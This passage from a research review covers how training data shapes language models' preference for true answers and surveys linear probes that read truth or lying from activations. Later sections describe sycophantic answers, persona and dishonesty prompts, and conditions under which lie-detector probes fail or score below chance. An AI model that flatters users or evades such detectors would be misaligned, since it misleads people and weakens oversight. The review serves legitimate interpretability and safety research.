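The wrong product is the correct one plus an offset from the table T, and the remainder of a divided by L determines which offset. With L = 1, the rule always adds the same number. With L = 64, the model has to learn 64 offsets, so the rule takes longer to describe but is still completely predictable once learned. Comparing the correct answer with only the wrong answer in the corpus made the 86M models' preference for correct answers seem to grow steadily, from 55.6% at L = 1 to 71.8% at L = 64. But the aggregate share was 55.6% at L = 1, 51.9% at L = 4, 52.6% at L = 16 and 51.3% at L = 64. Models that hadn't learned the table spread probability over several offsets, and the narrower comparison ignored most of that probability.

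The first condition in this series is also an exception to the result on coherent errors. Always adding the same number is a coherent false rule, and it allows only one wrong answer per problem, so splitting between wrong answers cannot affect the score. Yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size and reached 62.6% in the 3.5M model. The rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the other steps correct. Those steps may give the model more practice with true arithmetic, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that training never favors the truth over a consistent falsehood.

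Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version of the paper after these controls. The first was that the preference for correct answers grows with the description length of the false system. The second was that models prefer coherent errors to correct answers, which had only appeared true because the wrong solutions were shorter. The third was that models of every size prefer correct answers to random errors.

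### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Another experiment kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and varied only how they were selected for the corpus. The aggregate share covered the same kind of list for each problem, with about 17.5 wrong answers on average. In one corpus, the selection was random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add, a pattern that a model can learn. The models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and the test problems did not appear in training.

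The correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% with random choice, and between 43.1% and 44.7% with the learnable pattern. For the 474M model, it dropped from about 5 points above the null to about 7 points below. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which the models learned less well, the share was close to 49%. In a final corpus, the choice followed a fixed rule that depended on all the numbers in the problem. No model learned this rule, and the share returned to about 55%. The share therefore seems to depend more on whether the models can predict the choice than on whether a rule exists.

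At 474M, the models gave roughly 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 24% to the wrong answer selected by the false rule, and the remaining third to other wrong answers. The 43% share does not mean that the models believed the false rule, because the correct answer was still almost twice as probable as the one that rule selected. A model that had learned both rules perfectly would have split the probability equally between those two answers. The drop below 50% may reflect a shift toward the false rule or just less confidence in the correct answer, and Krestnikov did not keep the data needed to distinguish these explanations. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have become equally good at arithmetic.

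### Frequency and coherent errors

When one false rule produces all the errors, its frequency has a large effect. The 3.5M model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, in 85% at 70%, and in 90% at 80%. Pair accuracy is an adequate measure here because there is only one wrong answer to compare.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary text, using 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. In one corpus, each name had a consistent replacement, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs. The models therefore did not favor truth over consistent falsehood outside mathematics either, although this test did not control for length.

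Random replacements were impossible to score properly. Most paragraphs contain several names and so have too many possible wrong versions to list. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 alternatives. An 86M model trained only on unaltered paragraphs assigned 5.6% of the probability to the correct version, because it assigned a small amount to each of the others. The aggregate share works only where errors are few enough to list, which rules out most natural text.

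### A learned preference for formal text

In all these corpora, the correct and incorrect answers look alike. On the web, a careful article and a careless post usually differ in style, and a model might learn to give one more weight. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-2-7B, which Meta had already pretrained. The researchers invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies for each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. One version appeared in five texts in one style, and the other in five texts in another. They finetuned the model on all the texts, then compared the probabilities it assigned to plain statements of the two versions, such as two birthdays for the same person. Both versions were equally common, so a model unaffected by style would be expected to favor each 50% of the time.

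The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version in 63.9% of cases, and to the social media version in 60.7%. It favored scientific reports over both informal styles to a similar degree, and chose newspapers and scientific reports about equally often. It preferred correctly spelled text to badly spelled text in 59.5% of cases. The results varied a lot by type of fact. For birth dates, the model chose newspapers over novels in 80% of cases, but for employers it did so in only 55%. The preference remained when the test statements were written like a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching the style of the question. The preference was stronger in larger Pythia models.

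Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features of a text correlate with agreement with other texts. To test this, they divided invented newspaper names into groups A and B and added them to the start of the biographies. For some people, they also included neutral biographies with no named source, most of which agreed with group A. For the other people, the model saw only one biography from each group. When the neutral biographies instead supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference between A's and B's claims about these other people. As more of the neutral biographies agreed with A, the model increasingly preferred A's claims about them. It learned to do this even when all the biographies cited the same newspaper and the only clue to the group was whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

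The same method could undo the preference for formal text. When neutral biographies agreed equally often with newspapers and novels, the preference disappeared, and when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, it reversed. A fairly small amount of new text was enough to change the preference.

The model applied what it had learned about a source to new facts whose two versions appeared equally often, so it did more than count how often a claim appears. Learning about sources in this way could help a model favor a minority answer from a generally accurate source. The experiment didn't test that case, because neither version of a tested fact was in the minority. Neither version was true, either, because the people described did not exist. The model learned which source agrees with the majority, and if the majority is wrong, the same process would favor sources that share its errors.

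Ordinary text prediction could also explain the result. The test statements were plain sentences without a source, and most plain biographies in training agreed with A. A model that has learned this should predict that the next plain sentence will agree with A, even if it has no separate estimate of how reliable A is.

Later work suggests that style does not always have a strong effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes finetuning models on documents that support a false claim, after rewriting the documents to change how credible they looked. Replacing invented people and institutions with well-known ones had no strong effect, and neither did removing technical language. Consistency between the documents mattered more. The results may differ because these documents all supported the same claim, whereas the biographies set two styles against each other, so even a slight preference could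 decide the outcome.

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, studied false claims in prompts instead of training data. Across 16 models, formal wording and appeals to authority both made models accept a false claim more often than the average wording did. But speaking to the model as if to a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") was also among the most persuasive styles. That style doesn't seem like a sign of a reliable source, so a preference for formal wording in prompts may have little to do with credibility.

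### From small models to large ones

Researchers who train small models on invented data can change one property of the corpus, keep the rest almost the same and calculate the null in advance, which is impossible with a commercial model. There is some reason to expect similar mechanisms in larger models, because *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites evidence that small models trained on synthetic biographies store and retrieve facts in much the same way as large models do.

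Krestnikov's results changed between 3.5M and 86M parameters, and testing only the smaller models would have missed the preference for correct answers over random errors. From 418M to 3.08B parameters, the preference stayed at about 5 to 7 points without growing. This is weak evidence about much larger models, especially because the models in this range saw less than half of their training corpus. Other abilities do change with size. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 copied superficial patterns in some tasks throughout pretraining, while the 32-billion version often solved the same tasks, although its results fluctuated.

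Invented facts may also be unusually easy to separate. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models further on conflicting biographies and on conflicting versions of real facts. In both cases the conflict showed up in the last few layers as lower certainty about the answer. The researchers then copied in activations from a model trained without the conflict. In OPT-2.7B, one of the four, replacing the output of the most effective attention layer changed the answer in 67% of cases for invented people but only 30% for real facts. They also found more components that supported just one of the two answers when the facts were invented. A real fact has usually appeared in many contexts before the experiment, and its traces in the model are harder to isolate.

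The same isolation limits what we can conclude from Krestnikov's coherent errors. In the mathematical corpora, the false rule for expanding brackets has no consequences elsewhere. On the web, someone who used it would get wrong answers in physics, accounting and computer code, and other texts would contradict them. A large model might learn to give such a rule less weight because it fits badly with everything else, but might not do the same for a false claim about an obscure historical event. Krestnikov made a first attempt to test this by adding checks from other areas to the problems with coherent errors. Pair accuracy in the 3.5M model rose from 47% to 71%, but without the aggregate share for this corpus, it is unclear how much of the gain reflects a real preference for the correct answer.

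## Probes that read truth from a model's activations

Nobody can calculate what frequency matching would score for a large model trained on the web, so much of the work on such models looks for a truth direction in their activations instead.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to separate true statements from false ones using activations from OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by memorizing facts about one subject. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses this classifier to estimate what models know. But a network with hidden layers can compute part of the distinction between true and false itself, which is one reason to prefer a linear probe.

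### From labeled statements to a direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built most of their statements from templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". For the false statements about cities, they drew countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones. Otherwise a probe might have learned that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

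To choose where in the model to read, Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B a prompt with two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and copied activations from that run into the first, one position and layer at a time. Some of these copies pushed the model toward answering TRUE, including those at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model seems to summarize the sentence. They therefore read the activation $h$ at the full stop, in layer 15.

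Logistic regression turns $h$ into a probability that the statement is true:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the training statements. With labels $y_i = 1$ for true and $0$ for false, an optimizer chooses the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

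The other common method, familiar from steering, subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The two methods can find different directions even when every label is correct, because the direction that best separates true statements from false ones can differ from the direction in which truth moves the activations. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Truth adds (1, 0) and falsehood adds (−1, 0). Being about Europe, which is unrelated to truth, adds (1.8, 2.4), and not being about Europe adds (−1.8, −2.4). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly how the activation changes when a false statement becomes true. But a classifier using this direction would label a true statement that isn't about Europe as false, because its first coordinate is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Logistic regression finds the direction (0.8,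 −0.6). The unrelated property contributes 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 2.4 = 0 to the score along this direction, so every true statement scores 0.8 and every false one −0.8.

Marks and Tegmark correct the difference of means for this only when the test statements come from the same set as the training statements. They then use $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy, whichever probing method was used, which shared vocabulary or subject matter can hardly explain.

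### Searching without labels

Labels limit a probe to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by relying on a logical property of truth. If the answer "yes" to a question is true, the answer "no" is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each question $q_i$ out twice, once answered "yes" ($x_i^+$) and once answered "no" ($x_i^-$). It subtracts the average "yes" activation from all the "yes" versions and the average "no" activation from all the "no" versions, because otherwise the probe could simply detect which word ends the text. It then looks for a probe $p$ that minimizes

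$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. The second term is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1.

On ten question-answering and classification datasets, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. It reached 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one of the five built like today's chat models. Asking the models directly gave an average of 67.2% after a correction for their bias toward particular answers, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by beginning prompts with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models,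 but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the activations can contain the right answer when the output is wrong.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that reverses every answer has the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored each test under whichever reading was more accurate. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) discusses a deeper problem, which is that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge. For example, if most people would accept "yes", most would reject "no", so a probe for popular opinion would minimize this loss just as well as a probe for truth.

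### Why negation reversed the early probes

As Marks and Tegmark note, Levinstein and Herrmann had found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on statements containing the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions instead of one. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Then, roughly,

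$$h \approx \mu + t\,v_G + t\,s\,v_P$$

The vector $v_G$ marks truth regardless of wording, while $v_P$ marks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a feature could be close association, as between Beijing and China. That association is present in both the true statement "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China".

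The difference of means for affirmative statements is $2(v_G + v_P)$, and for negated statements it is $2(v_G - v_P)$. How well a probe made from the first works on the second depends on their product:

$$(v_G + v_P)\cdot(v_G - v_P) = |v_G|^2 - |v_P|^2$$

If $v_G$ is longer, the probe transfers. If the two are equally long, the affirmative and negated directions are at right angles and the probe can do no better than chance. If $v_P$ is longer, the probe systematically labels true negated statements as false.

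All three cases occur inside a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". Such probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probe was nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, $v_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $v_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, $v_G$ dominated and the probe also worked on negated sentences. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe a stage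 in the model's processing, which a researcher who reads only one layer may mistake for a fixed property of the model.

Training on affirmative and negated statements together largely cancels $v_P$. Bürger and colleagues used a linear classifier to detect, with 93.8% accuracy, lies that a model told in 52 realistic scenarios.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failures on negation come more from the models than from the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upward, four kinds of probe, including a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, gave similar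 results. However, the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. They also read only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, close to where $v_G$ and $v_P$ balance. Some of the apparent difference between weak and strong models may therefore reflect how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

To check the method, Bao and colleagues also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same probes on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes were reading something the model had learned.

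### Recalled facts and computed results

Probes that Bao and colleagues trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" and, somewhat less well, by "or". They also worked on trivia questions and on exam questions, where they did better than probes trained on other exam questions. Adding wrongly answered examples to the prompt had almost no effect. The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions repeatedly and kept only the answers that a probe rated as probably true. This kept 80% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, which implies that only about 20% of the discarded answers were correct.

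Probes perform worse when the model has to work something out. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Simpler statements about the cities posed no difficulty, so the model could locate each one, but here it also had to count. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can avoid counting, reached 0.57 on the lists of five. In arithmetic, true and false equations with one operation were easy to separate in late layers, but probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The models had at most about nine billion parameters, and the study didn't test whether they could solve these problems when asked, so some of the failures may be due to arithmetic the models cannot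 do.

In the same study, probes trained on one-step arithmetic at layer 25 also classified statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. This rose to 1.0 when a question such as "Is the following correct?" came before each statement. But for simple facts, the direction found with the question was almost at right angles to the one found without it, so a probe built for one kind of prompt can fail on another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered the statements themselves and likewise concluded that the truth signal depends on superficial resemblance.

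### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe that labels every statement true or false has no category for statements the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third category in a study of 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made up names that exist neither in reality nor in fiction and used them in sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Conventional probes often labeled these sentences true or false with high confidence.

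Their alternative consists of three linear probes, which separate true statements from everything else, false statements from everything else, and unknowable statements from everything else. After rescaling the three scores to $z_k$, they convert them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probe searches all the tokens in a sentence for the few that carry the signal, because the truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be determined until the last word. It then uses held-out examples to turn its scores into sets of possible labels, which include the correct label at a guaranteed rate. A set containing both "true" and "false" indicates uncertainty. The probe transferred better between cities, medicines and word definitions than the other five methods tested, including asking the model.

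The "is true" and "is false" directions were not exactly opposite, as they would be if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode the two asymmetrically, but the design could produce some of this asymmetry by itself. Suppose true and false statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and statements with unfamiliar names lie at (0, 3). Truth and falsehood are then symmetric, yet the difference of means between true statements and the other two groups is (1.5, −1.5), and for false statements it is (−1.5, −1.5). These directions are at right angles because both also point away from unfamiliar names. It is also unclear whether the third probe detects missing knowledge or only strange words. A harder test would use real but obscure places.

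### One direction or many

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and whether a described action is ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four. All five probes failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic answers, in which the model had dropped its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They failed similarly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

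Ordinary angles between probe directions predict such successes and failures poorly, because activations hardly vary at all along most of the model's 8,192 dimensions. The study therefore weights the comparison between two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

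This accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Post-training appears to move the model's representation of sycophancy away from those of the other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on four of the five kinds (all but ethics) detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

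A probe trained on all the domains together was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. The researchers then removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that worked for one domain and were near chance elsewhere. They conclude that there are both general and specialized truth directions.

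The specialized directions are well supported. The general ones are harder to interpret. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a single probe can add up several specialized directions and do well in every domain, even if the model never computes a common notion of truth, as the researchers acknowledge. The transfer from one kind of truth to another, without joint training, is better evidence that the model represents something shared across domains.

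### Truth or wide agreement

Researchers train probes on statements whose truth nobody disputes, and the model's training text almost always states such facts correctly and often. Wide agreement is therefore a confound, because a probe could be just as accurate on a model that represented how widely a statement is accepted but not whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe, and Bao and colleagues write that their probes probably capture an overlap between the two.

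Testing a probe on new domains doesn't distinguish truth from agreement with the training text if the two also coincide there. Transfer to sentences with "and" and "not" rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe reads how often a sentence occurred, since few documents say in one sentence that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. But a model could work out whether people would accept each half and combine the results. The probes' success with fiction fits agreement slightly better than truth. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is well supported by what people have written, although no such event took place. The sentence can also be read as a true claim about a novel, so this is only weak evidence.

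Equations with three operations could separate the two explanations, because most of them probably never appear in the training text. The probes did worst on these equations, but a small model that never computes the answer can't represent whether an equation is true or whether it agrees with the training text. The test needs a model that can calculate the answer in a single pass through its layers. Outside mathematics, it needs claims that are labeled correctly but that most of the training text gets wrong.

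### Reading a signal and showing that the model uses it

Even an accurate probe may read information that later layers don't use. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark added their truth directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE toward TRUE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In Llama-2-13B, with probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and tested on Spanish words, the difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression scored 0.33, though both classified the statements about equally well. A direction that separated probable from improbable text scored 0.70 despite being a poor guide to truth, so moving the model's answers is not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

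The gap between the two methods is what the two-coordinate example would lead us to expect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined a whole range of directions between them in three newer models:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for variation within each class, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means. To keep the comparison fair, every push was scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the direction that classified best had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

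The direction that steers best has differed between experiments. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations just before the word that completes a statement, and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. The difference of means had the weakest effect of the four directions they tested (0.155 in standardized units). Their own "is true" direction had the strongest, at 0.439. The direction from Bürger and colleagues was close behind at 0.411, although it was worse at classifying statements from new domains. Marks and Tegmark had instead asked the model to judge a finished statement, which may depend on a different part of its computation than recalling a name does.

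*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested steering on 1,024 factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the specialized directions slightly raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one, by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The gains came mainly on questions where the model already gave the correct answer a higher probability. Steering made almost no difference on questions where the wrong answer initially had the higher probability.

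## Tests that set truth against likelihood and role-play

Wide agreement and other properties can coincide with truth in a probe's data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the truth probes of the time had probably learned one of these properties instead of truth. Testing the probes on more sentences of the same kind would not reveal this.

Their evidence came from negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on scientific facts, a subject missing from the classifier's training data. It was right 81 to 83% of the time on these facts, but only 37 to 41% of the time on negated versions of such facts. They then trained new classifiers on data that included the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies. These classifiers had seen the label for "The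 earth orbits the sun" and many examples of how negation reverses a label, but they were still right only 53 to 60% of the time on statements like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun."

Bürger and colleagues later explained much of this failure with their two directions, and training on both kinds of sentence largely fixes it. The objection still holds, though, because it applies to any other property that happens to correlate with truth, and nobody has a full list of those properties.

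### Cues in the wording of benchmarks

Some of these properties are very simple. Of the six surface features used by the question-blind classifier for TruthfulQA, the number of negations mattered most. When Namjoo and colleagues left it out, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 62.5%. This is to some extent natural in a test of misconceptions, but such patterns are harder to justify in other benchmarks. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so the same six features separate them with an AUROC of 0.973.

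A probe can also learn such stylistic cues. Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on nine models' representations of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one (long, hedged and starting with a negation) and the true answer was a bare assertion. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs, compared with 63.4% of another 131 pairs written without regard to style.

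The researchers also made a cleaner version of TruthfulQA. They repeatedly removed the question whose answers most reinforced the surface pattern, then put back any they could without exceeding a set limit. This left 476 of 790 questions, on which the six features were right only 52.2% of the time. Training on the cleaned set significantly improved five of the nine classifiers on the reversed pairs. The one for Llama-3.2-3B rose to 45.0%, still worse than guessing, so it had probably picked up other cues.

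### Conditions for calling a state a belief

If accuracy on a test set isn't enough, it helps to say what would be. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions:

- Accuracy: the internal state should match the facts on subjects where we would expect the model to know them.
- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together, so that a model which represents a claim as true represents its negation as false.
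- Uniformity: the same representation should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces text.

The more fully an internal state meets these conditions, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Researchers look for beliefs inside a language model because the usual behavioral methods don't work on it. An economist can offer a person a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true and see which bet she takes, but a language model can't collect the money.

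Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained only to predict text may still track truth. They think critics who consider the search for truth-tracking pointless confuse the goal of training with the means a model uses to reach it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people track the truth in some areas because doing so is useful.

Their conditions are demanding, but a model could largely satisfy them without tracking truth. A model that consistently believed whatever its corpus supported would have fairly coherent and uniform beliefs, would use them, and would be accurate wherever the corpus was. Meeting the conditions would establish that the model has something like beliefs, but not where those beliefs come from.

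### Personas who deny the facts

True sentences are often also more probable, so a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting likelihood. Marks and Tegmark built a direction from probable and improbable text, and it separated true statements from false ones poorly. This makes it hard to argue that truth probes detect only likelihood, but it doesn't show how a probe will behave when the false answer is the more likely one.

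In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts through role-play in a much broader test. They gave three chat models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The 15 personas also included an astrologer, a medieval physician, a phrenologist, a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each persona, the models answered roughly 100 yes-or-no questions on which the persona's beliefs conflict with the facts, both in character and as ordinary assistants. A judge model and then one of the researchers checked the answers. This left 1,486 questions to which each model had given one true and one false answer, for a total of 8,916 responses.

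In the simplest test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. Only false answers come with a persona prompt, so a probe can get a perfect score just by detecting that prompt. To rule this out, the researchers also placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. For example, a sentence about the overwhelming evidence for the Moon landing appears as the model's own reply after a prompt to play a conspiracy theorist.

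Three smaller datasets each oppose truth to one other property:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds of this, the wrong answer to the next question is more probable than the right one, in every test pair.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes someone called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree with her.
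- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

All the earlier probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. The study took eight from previous work and added a chat version of the one based on simple facts. These are their AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B (chance is 0.5):

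| What the probe learned from | Each answer's own prompt | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
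| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

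Most of the earlier probes scored well until both answers had the same persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. It scored 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt instead, so text from a different context isn't the main cause of the drop. The compliance results are worse. A score of 0.032 means that the probe almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one, which couldn't come from noise. The only probe to do well on compliance got every comparison wrong on persona belief. On Llama, every earlier probe therefore fell below chance on at least one test.

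The Gemma results are more mixed. On Gemma 3, the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt never scored below 0.67, and it scored 0.934 to the new probe's 0.900 when both answers followed the persona prompt. In that test, the probe based on "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 0.116 on Gemma 3 and 0.916 on Gemma 4, so the same method can give nearly opposite results in two models from the same developer. The "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound datasets for Gemma 4, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Some other property must be causing the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues haven't identified it.

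The likelihood test may also be easier to pass than it looks. In the example printed in the paper, the quiz prompt gives the correct answer to each question as a "factual assessment" before the model replies. A probe could pass by detecting whether the reply agrees with the prompt, without using any information the model has learned about prime numbers.

### How the new probe avoids the confounds

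The new probe is a logistic regression trained on statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. Two thirds of its training data are ordinary affirmative and negated facts inside a chat. The rest are questions with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, and "Yes" is labelled true even though it violates the instruction. The models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the wrong answer the prompt required, so truth conflicts with both likelihood and compliance in these examples.

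The researchers added their changes one at a time. They first read the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, which raised the score under the shared persona prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Putting the facts into a chat changed that score little (0.885). Adding the questions that the model was ordered to answer wrongly brought it to about 0.98 and raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

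The researchers say the perfect scores on the confound datasets are not very surprising, because they designed the training data to break those associations. The persona results are better evidence because the probe was not trained on the flat-earther or phrenologist personas, although telling the model to answer "No" and telling it to be a flat-earther both push it toward a false reply. The probe did worst on fictional worlds, scoring 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. The models' training text describes that world at length and fairly consistently, and the researchers suggest that models may not fully separate its facts from real ones.

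In this study, "truth" means the default belief of the model's ordinary assistant persona. For each question, the researchers sampled five answers under the assistant prompt and kept the question only if those answers were correct. A probe for what the assistant would normally say would therefore get the same scores as a probe for what is true. The assistant's default belief is the right target for catching a model that says something other than what it knows, but using it leaves out every question that the assistant gets wrong. The questions also don't separate truth from agreement with the corpus, since the written record overwhelmingly supports a round Earth. The new probe recovers the model's usual answer when the model is under pressure to give another, but that usual answer could still come entirely from the corpus.

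### Context that should not matter

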